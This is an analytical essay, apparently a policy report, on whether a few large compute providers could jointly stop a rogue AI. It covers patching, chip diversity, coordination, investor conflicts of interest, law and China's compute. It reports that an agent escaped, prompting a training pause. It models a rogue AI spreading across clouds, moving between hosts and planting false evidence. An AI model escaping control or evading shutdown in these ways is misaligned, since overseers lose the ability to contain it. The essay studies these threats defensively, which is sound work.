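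Wide use therefore doesn't guarantee enough careful attention. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had one full-time staff member, according to a Reuters interview that Whittaker cites. Bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same. Nvidia has far more money to spend on its toolkit, but Wiz found a similar flaw in it in 2024. AI may strengthen the argument from scrutiny by making old code much easier to examine, though attackers can examine the same code.

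The repair went better. The researchers and the foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on October 21, and Whittaker thinks this probably protected many servers. Distributing the fixes early would have been much harder if thousands of small hosts had run most of the world's websites, because each extra recipient could have leaked the secret. Concentrated compute has the same advantage, since a handful of companies could patch most of the world's accelerators before attackers learned of a flaw.

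Even so, the PHP flaws did not stay completely secret. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit them came on October 17, four days before the fixes. By October 26, one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easier to exploit, but there was no sign of mass exploitation. That was partly luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

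Many websites may remain vulnerable for years. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and earlier versions will not get an official fix. A large cloud company is less likely to leave its accelerators on abandoned software than some small owners of compute and some people who run open-weight models.

### The cost of patching quickly

Quick fixes can cause failures. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US air traffic system and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. The outages are therefore not an example of common-mode failure, but two of them are relevant to patching.

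The NSA lost an internal network for classified information on November 17, during what it called scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more specific, telling Fox News that some NSA systems had not restarted as expected after staff patched them in response to the PHP alert.

Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It did not say what the fix was for, so the defect may have had nothing to do with a rushed security patch. But the outage suggests that a slow rollout can miss a fault, as Google's staged release of new code did before its worldwide outage in June 2025.

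Providers have a strong reason to install security patches quickly once they are published. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use AI to study patches, identify the flaws they fix and exploit those flaws on unpatched machines.

Suppose a provider patches 5% of its fleet each day so that it can catch problems early. It needs 20 days to finish, and the unpatched servers stay exposed until then. Patching everything on the first day would close that gap, but a faulty patch could stop the whole fleet. Real updates can take about as long as the slower option. When Amazon patched its container software in November 2025, AWS told customers that servers with limits on interruptions would get the fix within 21 days of their launch. Accelerator owners have a particular reason to want such limits, because a restart can interrupt a training run that has been going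 for weeks.

A takeover is worse for defenders than an outage, which is a reason to patch quickly when a flaw would give an attacker control of machines. But if all the large providers installed the same faulty patch on the same day, defenders could lose most of their compute when they might need it. Providers could avoid this by patching at different times, though the last to patch would be exposed to the original flaw for longest.

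### How different are the chips?

Google has by far the most distinctive fleet. At the end of 2025, its own TPU chips made up roughly three-quarters of its compute, or slightly more. Amazon also has its own chip, Trainium. Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX rely mainly on Nvidia. Microsoft and Meta also have their own chips, but they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon do, according to Epoch AI.

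Google and Amazon still buy many Nvidia chips, partly because cloud customers want them. According to Epoch AI, Google had ordered 400,000 Nvidia GB200s by August 2024, and one industry analyst claims that a shortage of TPUs has forced Google to buy many GPUs. A flaw in Nvidia's software would therefore affect all five hyperscalers, but not most of Google's compute.

The world's compute is more concentrated by chip designer than by owner. Nvidia's chips make up most of it. If they account for 60%, Google's TPUs for 20%, and four other kinds of chip for 5% each, the concentration index *H* is about 0.41, three times the 0.13 for owners. A flaw that let an attacker take over every Nvidia machine would leave defenders with 40% of the world's compute, half of it Google's TPUs. This is an extreme case, because someone would probably notice before an attacker reached every machine. Still, splitting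 Nvidia's chips among more owners would probably add less protection than the ownership figures imply.

Servers with different accelerators also depend on some of the same components. A server with TPUs or Trainium chips needs an ordinary processor to run Linux, and it may use the same container tools and scheduler as a GPU server. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of flaws that affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. The companies had separately used the same general technique to make their processors faster, so buying from different designers gave customers less protection than they might have expected.

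The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators. An earthquake or a war could stop the supply of all of them, but chips already in data centres would keep working under the same owners. Tampering at the factory would be more dangerous because it could put a hidden weakness in chips used by different companies. An attacker would probably have to alter each company's design separately, though, so using several kinds of chip would still make a worldwide takeover harder.

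## Could a few compute providers act together in time?

A few large providers could probably agree on a response to a rogue AI faster than hundreds of small ones, but there is little evidence that they could do it within days. Technology companies have worked together against shared threats several times, usually over weeks or months, with each company mainly protecting its own systems. AI companies now share information and help one another find software flaws, but none of their published arrangements seems to require a company to stop a computing job at another company's request.

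### Why small groups find it easier

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often manage to supply shared goods when large groups don't. Everyone benefits from a shared good, including those who paid nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the cost to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay anyway. If the good is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C*, a member who gets a fraction *F* of the benefit gains by paying for all of it when

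*F* × *V* > *C*

Suppose investigating a suspicious model costs $10 million and saves compute holders $100 million, divided in proportion to their fleets. Any company with more than 10% of the world's compute would save more than it spent, even if it paid for the whole investigation. Google and Meta both had that much at the end of 2025. If five hundred companies had equal fleets, each would save only $200,000, and none would pay for the investigation alone.

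A small group can also succeed when no member gains that much, if the members can see what the others contribute, because each can then make its own help conditional on theirs. Compute providers only partly meet these conditions. They would all lose a lot in a catastrophe, but a provider can't see the jobs on a competitor's machines, so it would have trouble checking that the competitor had stopped a rogue AI.

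Having few providers becomes a weakness when a joint effort needs all of them. The five hyperscalers together have 71% of the world's compute, but only about 46% without Google. A company might refuse to take part because it doubts the evidence, wants better terms or is itself compromised. Even a small holdout could defeat an attempt to keep compute from a rogue AI.

### Three times companies acted together

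| Case | Main participants | Elapsed time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | Google, Intel, AMD, Arm, large clouds, makers of operating systems | seven months from first report to publication | the largest clouds were mostly protected in time, but many small ones were unprepared |
| HTTP/2 Rapid Reset, 2023 | Google, AWS, Cloudflare | about six and a half weeks from early attacks to joint publication | the three companies withstood record attacks and helped others prepare |
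| TrickBot, 2020 | Microsoft, security and telecoms companies, a US court | six days from announcement to disabling 94% of known servers | serious disruption, but the criminals continued |

Google researchers told chipmakers about the Spectre flaw in June 2017. The companies planned to disclose it and a related flaw, Meltdown, on January 9, 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, and the news came out about a week early. By then AWS had protected nearly all its virtual servers. Many smaller cloud companies and the US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the news. The small group had kept the secret for months partly by leaving out others who needed to know. Some of Intel's first fixes also made computers restart unexpectedly, and Intel asked customers to stop installing them.

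Rapid Reset was an attack already under way. It exploited HTTP/2, a common protocol for loading web pages, by opening huge numbers of requests and immediately cancelling them. Servers still did work for each request, but the cancellations kept the attacker under the usual limit on open requests. Google recorded a peak of 398 million requests per second. Google, AWS and Cloudflare each blocked the attacks on their own networks, and spent the following weeks preparing a joint announcement with the makers of other server software. Blocking the attacks was much faster because the companies did not need one another's permission to defend themselves.

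TrickBot is the closest of the three to a contest with a rogue AI, because the opponent kept rebuilding. It was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. Microsoft investigated, then got a court order to disable the servers that controlled it, and partners in several countries helped. Microsoft first identified 69 servers and disabled 62. Within days the criminals tried to add 59 more, and the companies disabled 58 of them. But TrickBot's operators kept going in some form until early 2022. A rogue AI might replace its servers much faster, and it would need only a few surviving copies to start again.

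### What AI companies already share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). Four of the five hyperscalers already belong to it. Oracle, the fifth, is not a member, and neither are SpaceX and CoreWeave.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models (such as ways to bypass their safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. These capabilities include acting autonomously, so a company could use the agreement to warn others about a model that might go rogue. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including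 collections of jailbreaks. This is the forum's own assessment, and a collection of jailbreaks is much less urgent than a warning that agents are spreading between clouds.

The members have also cooperated against a common opponent. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were sharing methods for detecting Chinese companies that copied their models by training on the models' answers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Frontier Model Forum*. This fits Olson's first condition well, since each of the three was losing something valuable.

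Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders early access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they can fix their software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. The programme started in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

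The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the time of the update, it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Many of the reports were recent, so that share understates how many the maintainers would eventually fix. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

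Glasswing shows that one company can supply a shared good quickly and that a small group can use it. The work left to volunteers outside the group was slow. The programme also makes many defenders dependent on one model, which would be a problem if that model were the one they needed to stop.

Companies find it easier to agree on a warning than on a response. Sabin (2026) reports in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter in August 2026 urging governments and technology companies to prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks. The letter did not require signatories to cut off service to any customer.

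### What stopping a rogue AI would require

Someone has to detect the rogue AI first, and having few providers does little to speed that up. OpenAI needed about a week in July to discover what its own agents had done. But once a company knows, having few providers helps a lot, because five companies have only 10 pairs that might need to talk directly, compared with almost 125,000 for five hundred companies.

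The company then has to give the others evidence they can check, such as the accounts the AI used, the addresses it contacted and the identity of the model. In a RAND exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants advised the US president as a simulated National Security Council committee. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies attribution as a key need for any international response. According to RAND's full report, the players learned roughly a week into the scenario that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The organisers told them this, whereas real officials might still be arguing about it after a week, especially if the AI had planted evidence against a foreign government.

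Providers would also need a communication channel that the AI could not read. Their email may run on the same clouds they are trying to secure, and the Storm-0558 breach showed how much an intruder can learn from stolen mail. Providers could, with little effort, prepare a list of people to phone and a way to confirm their identities despite AI-generated voices.

A provider usually has the authority to suspend a customer that threatens its systems, but it would need another company's consent or a government's help to stop jobs on that company's machines. If the providers cut off the AI one after another, it could move its copies to providers that had not yet acted. The providers would therefore have to agree on a time to cut it off, and developers would have to help identify the jobs running it.

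Finally, some defensive systems have to stay on, as the Washington exercise suggested. Providers could set aside machines with separate credentials and a different developer's model, then test whether those machines still work when the main control planes are down.

Suppose a rogue deployment starts with 1,000 H100e and doubles every three days. It would have about 5,000 H100e after a week. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass 20 million, the world total at the end of 2025, after 43 days, slightly less time than the companies took to announce Rapid Reset. The AI would run out of easy targets long before then, and someone would notice. But at this speed, companies that responded within a week might still face a small deployment, while a response after six weeks would be far too late.

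### The cost of acting without agreement

If providers couldn't contain a rogue AI, a government might consider measures that don't need their cooperation. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three extreme options that a government could, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised "tool AI" built to fight the rogue system.

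A nuclear weapon exploding high above the Earth would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power grids over a very large area. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. A pulse meant for data centres would also hit hospitals and water systems, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. Using one makes little sense against a rogue AI in a few large data centres whose owners can cut the power. It would be a last resort against copies scattered over many machines, some of which might survive.

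A global internet shutdown would do less permanent damage, but it would interrupt payments, deliveries and medical services. It would also be hard for one government to carry out, because the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Copies already inside a data centre could keep working there, and defenders would lose much of their ability to find them.

Tool AI could leave most services running. It might search for copies of the rogue model, or take over vulnerable machines before the rogue AI did. But it would have to enter computers without their owners' consent, and a program able to spread worldwide and beat a rogue AI could itself be difficult to stop.

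All three options have such serious drawbacks that even a modest chance of avoiding the need for them would justify a good deal of preparation by the large providers.

### What the law allows

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but sharing the technical signs of an attack is usually safe. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to refuse a particular customer is riskier because it can look like a boycott, and an agreement to hold back better products can look like a restriction on output. A court might accept either agreement as a reasonable response to a real danger, but its ruling would come long after company lawyers had to decide.

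The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection. It limits their liability for sharing cyber-threat information and exempts them from antitrust law when, for security purposes, they exchange such information or help each other deal with a threat. It does not let them damage other people's systems. The Act probably protects a warning about agents that are breaking into networks. It is less clear whether the Act covers test results suggesting that a model is misaligned before it has attacked anything, which is when a warning would be most useful. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer protections for sharing information about AI risks.

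Even the existing protection may not last. The law's original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. It is due to expire again on December 11, 2026, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the law lapsed, companies could still share warnings, but their lawyers would have more reason to delay them.

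### Can two rivals agree on a limit?

Developers are now trying to agree on slower measures than an emergency shutdown. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

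The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. That corresponds to a loss of 0.69, within the 0.68 to 0.7 range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

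Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because their models split text differently. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If two models predict a passage equally well, but the second splits it into 30% more tokens, a loss of 0.90 per token for the first is equivalent to 0.69 for the second. A fairly easy solution is to test all models on the same text and measure the loss per character.

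Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. It leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers to do more of that later training.

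Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of how a developer could game such a limit. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would catch that, but they might have to read a company's training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Developers could also keep discovering better methods without using them, then advance very quickly if one of them broke the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still think the limits would help, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

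The exchange went well by Olson's standards in one respect, because both companies disclosed some data that developers rarely publish. But they have not agreed on a limit, and OpenAI's statement does not specify where the first one should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. Few companies are likely to keep accepting that disadvantage if their rivals don't.

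Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could be the missing referee if it were independent enough to rule against its founders. But an emergency shutdown would also require cooperation from the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX.

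## Would a provider act against a developer it profits from?

A cloud provider with clear proof that a developer's AI had gone rogue would probably cut it off, because the AI would threaten the provider too. If the warning is uncertain, the provider's financial interests may affect how much evidence it demands. A provider that has invested in the developer can lose a lot of money by acting on a false alarm, while one that competes with the developer may gain from it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all invest in developers they host and also compete with them.

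### Who pays whom

Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, describes these ties in unusual detail. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

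The three minimums total $276.2 billion in an amended version of the filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, so the minimums equal about four years of revenue at that rate.

| Supplier and developer | Supplier's investment | Developer's spending commitment |
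|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | about 27% of the company in October 2025 | another $250 billion of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 |
| Google and Anthropic | about $10 billion in March 2026, on top of earlier investments; up to $20 billion more | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion from 2023 to 2025 and about $5 billion in April 2026; up to $15 billion more | at least $110 billion |
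| Microsoft and Anthropic | up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | at least $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | none reported | up to $120.5 billion |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | indirect, through hosts that buy Nvidia's chips |

The figure for Amazon's earlier investment comes from Amazon's quarterly report, as summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Nvidia figure and the figure for Microsoft's investment in Anthropic come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave, another of its customers. Nvidia doesn't run the data centres, so it could delay new chips but couldn't stop a job running on chips already delivered.

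Much of this money comes back to the supplier, because Anthropic will spend a large part of what it raises on compute. Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so Amazon would interrupt its own investment plan if it halted Anthropic's work for long.

The investors have few formal powers over Anthropic. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board, and the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder decisions. Google and Amazon have agreed to limit their stakes to 14.99% and 12%, though each can waive its own limit. Their influence comes mostly from the chips and money they supply.

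Anthropic warns investors that the suppliers it depends on could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete, according to a filing quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

SpaceX, which rents much of its computing fleet to Anthropic, also trains the rival model Grok. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

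### One alarm, three landlords

Suppose a provider's security team sees jobs from its largest customer, an AI developer, contacting machines they have no obvious reason to contact. The developer insists that its agents are working normally, and the provider can't see inside the jobs. The provider can halt the jobs for a day while both companies investigate, or wait for better evidence.

A neutral landlord would lose a day's rent and might face a claim for breach of contract. At the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX from December, a day's rent is about $100 million. In return, the landlord would protect its own network and its other tenants if the alarm was real.

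An investor would lose the rent too, and its stake could fall in value if news of the halt got out, because customers might leave the developer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. But an investor also has more reason to stop a real rogue AI early, since a disaster could destroy much of the developer's value.

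A provider that competes with the developer would lose the rent the developer pays but might pick up some of the developer's customers. If the halt became permanent, the provider could also use the chips for its own models.

Let *F* be what the host loses by stopping on a false alarm, *R* what it saves by stopping on a real one, and *p* the chance that the alarm is real. On financial grounds alone, the host should stop when

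*p* > *F* / (*F* + *R*)

The numbers below are invented to show how the incentives differ. The investor has a $50 billion stake, which loses 4% of its value after a false alarm. If the alarm is real, stopping early saves 10% of the stake.

| Who decides | Cost of stopping on a false alarm | Saving from stopping on a real one | Stops when the chance it is real exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
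| Neutral landlord | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | 9% |
| Investor | $2.1 billion | $6 billion | 26% |
| Competitor that gains $0.15 billion in new business | none; it makes $0.05 billion | $1 billion | 0% |

Even the neutral landlord waits too long, because most of the harm from a rogue AI would fall on other people. The investor waits longer still. If it thinks nobody would trace the harm back to the developer, its stake gives it no extra reason to act early, and its threshold for acting rises to 68%. The competitor would profit from a halt even if it knew the alarm was false.

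Concern about its reputation could reverse that result for a competitor. If a false alarm also cost it $500 million in future rent from nervous tenants, it would not act until the chance of a real problem reached 31%, a higher threshold than the investor's. SpaceX has reason to worry about this, because renting out compute is now its main source of income. But a host that depends less on other tenants has less reason to hold back to protect its reputation.

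Anthropic's contracts also make a long halt much riskier for the host than a short one. If Amazon reversed a wrongful halt within a day, Anthropic would probably still be bound by their agreement. If the halt lasted weeks, it might count as a serious breach that Amazon had failed to fix, and Amazon could then lose its claim to much of the guaranteed $110 billion. A host therefore has good reason to keep halts short, which works well if a day is long enough to investigate.

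A provider and a developer could reduce these biases by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify a short pause. The developer could give up its right to sue over the pause, and the provider could promise not to reuse the chips or approach the developer's customers during it. An outside expert could decide whether the pause should continue.

### A competitor with its hand on the switch

In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity it rents to Anthropic "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was scarce, or that it could use the capacity for its own models. SpaceX was arguing that it did not depend on the contract, so it had a reason to make Anthropic sound easy to replace. Anthropic has since become a much larger customer, which would make it harder to replace.

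Elon Musk has given two different reasons why SpaceX might take its compute back from Anthropic. When the companies announced the deal in May, he wrote that SpaceX could reclaim it if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found no such clause in the press release and could not establish whether the contract had one. Later that month, Musk wrote that SpaceX might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

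A third possible reason is to raise the price. According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could end its agreement with Anthropic during a shortage and offer the same capacity back at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the contract carries risk for both sides, since SpaceX's income would fall if compute became cheap.

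Nothing in these remarks shows that SpaceX would invent a safety problem. But a host with several financial reasons to end a lease would have trouble convincing its tenant that a safety warning was sincere. Anthropic might then lose hours arguing about SpaceX's motives instead of checking its model.

### When providers did cut customers off

On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend its service the next day. In the preceding weeks, AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and concluded that Parler could not reliably remove such posts. Parler sued, alleging that AWS wanted to help Twitter, which was also an AWS customer. A judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler was back online about five weeks later with a different host.

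Microsoft took longer to act against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. A review that Microsoft published in May 2025 found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then began another review, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It kept other Israeli defence business.

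Both companies had the power to stop a customer, and Microsoft could withdraw particular services without closing every account. But they acted under heavy public pressure, and Microsoft learned the crucial facts from journalists. It said its second review relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's content. A rogue AI might leave no public evidence like Parler's posts, and if it were spreading, seven weeks would be far too long for a provider to take to act.

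Providers lost very little money when they gave up Parler or part of one military contract, so neither case tested the conflict of interest. A host could lose billions of dollars by cutting off OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Do investors know more than outsiders?

Cloud providers that invest in a developer may still be better placed than other providers to notice a problem and press the developer to fix it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the rights Microsoft gained through its partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google through theirs with Anthropic. It draws on confidential documents from all five companies, but often redacts which provider had which rights.

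The FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the host's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the host advance notice of important decisions. Some partnerships also gave the host exclusive or preferential treatment. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on the host's cloud.

The hosts also received a great deal of information about their partners. At least one could see how many customers its partner had and how the partner's own service was performing, and one received weekly revenue figures. Some had access to model specifications and development methods. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, which one of the companies called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

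An engineer working alongside the developer's staff might notice strange behaviour that a provider watching only network traffic would miss. But most of the information the FTC describes is commercial, and revenue figures would not reveal a rogue job. The FTC staff were studying competition, and the companies' information dates from September 2024 or earlier, so the report is only indirect evidence of what a provider would learn in an emergency.

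The 2023 crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI suggests that an investor can have a lot of leverage over a developer but little information about its decisions. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but learned of the board's decision only shortly before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, which helped force his return. Microsoft used its leverage to protect the business, and an investor might do the same if a developer's board wanted to halt a profitable model.

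Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also made it less dependent on OpenAI. The FTC report quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying during the crisis that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". That would make it easier for Microsoft to cut OpenAI off. But if the problem lay in a model that Microsoft also ran, cutting off OpenAI would leave Microsoft's own copies running.

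In separate merger reviews, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it.

The CMA's latest action on cloud services is mainly about making it easier for customers to switch providers. Its 2025 investigation found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power and that each received up to 40% of UK customers' cloud spending. It recommended investigating both for "strategic market status", which can lead to binding rules. As the law firm Macfarlanes points out, the CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to prioritise those investigations. It chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead.

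The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) relies for now on voluntary steps for cloud services. Both companies will drop data-transfer fees for UK customers switching provider and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. These steps don't limit what a host can learn about a developer or demand from it. They should make it somewhat easier to leave a host that abuses its position, but a developer that has promised to spend $110 billion faces much larger obstacles than transfer fees.

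### Does using several hosts solve the problem?

It is harder for a provider to pressure a developer that also uses other providers. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different providers, and Forlini reports that the company presents it as a way to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic has committed roughly $397 billion to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, with the largest share, about 31%, going to Google.

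Those totals make Anthropic's spending look less concentrated than it may be in 2027. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would come to roughly $35 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. Its payments to SpaceX, at $3.1 billion a month, come to about $37 billion a year, so about half the money would go to a direct competitor that can end its contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The real share will probably be lower, because Anthropic can spend more than the minimum with the other three. But if SpaceX left, Anthropic might not find replacement chips quickly. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that contracted capacity does not necessarily have power, permits and a connection.

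Using several hosts protects a developer if one of them halts its work without good reason, but it also makes a justified halt less effective. If SpaceX stopped a suspicious job, Anthropic's software might restart it on Amazon's or Google's chips, as it would after an ordinary hardware failure. A rogue AI with access to that software could move the work deliberately. SpaceX would therefore have to persuade Anthropic to block the job everywhere, or persuade the other hosts, each with its own money at stake, to act too.

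## Should rival states' compute be counted on the defenders' side?

Defenders would currently have a large majority of the world's compute whether or not they counted China's share. China is the only rival of the United States with a substantial stock of AI chips, and Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Whether defenders can count on China matters much more for denying compute to a rogue AI, because the AI could survive on a small fraction of that 5%, and only people in China could easily switch those machines off.

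### China has more buildings than chips

Epoch AI gets its figure of 5% by adding up the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China have bought. That share has been falling. The figure leaves out smuggled chips, but they probably wouldn't change it much. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024. Even if they were all H100s, 100,000 chips would be only 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025.

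The 5% also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Outsiders know little about this capacity, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs customer checks to find out how China uses compute. But the foreign owner of rented chips can cut off a Chinese customer, so these chips are easier to deny to a rogue AI than chips in China.

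The American remote-access rule of November 2026 applies even to small amounts of compute. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre needs licensed chips once it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

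The rule could reduce the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. But if those companies replaced it with Huawei chips at home, defenders elsewhere could no longer cut off their access.

China's share is much larger by some measures. In the 2025 dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China hosted 15% of the computing performance and the United States about 75%. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 GW of data-centre capacity in China, about a fifth of the total they track worldwide. But they count data centres of all kinds, including those full of ordinary servers.

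Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how far China is behind in AI chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use. Blurred colours on the rooftop fans suggested which buildings were running. From this evidence and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had 81,000 H100 equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

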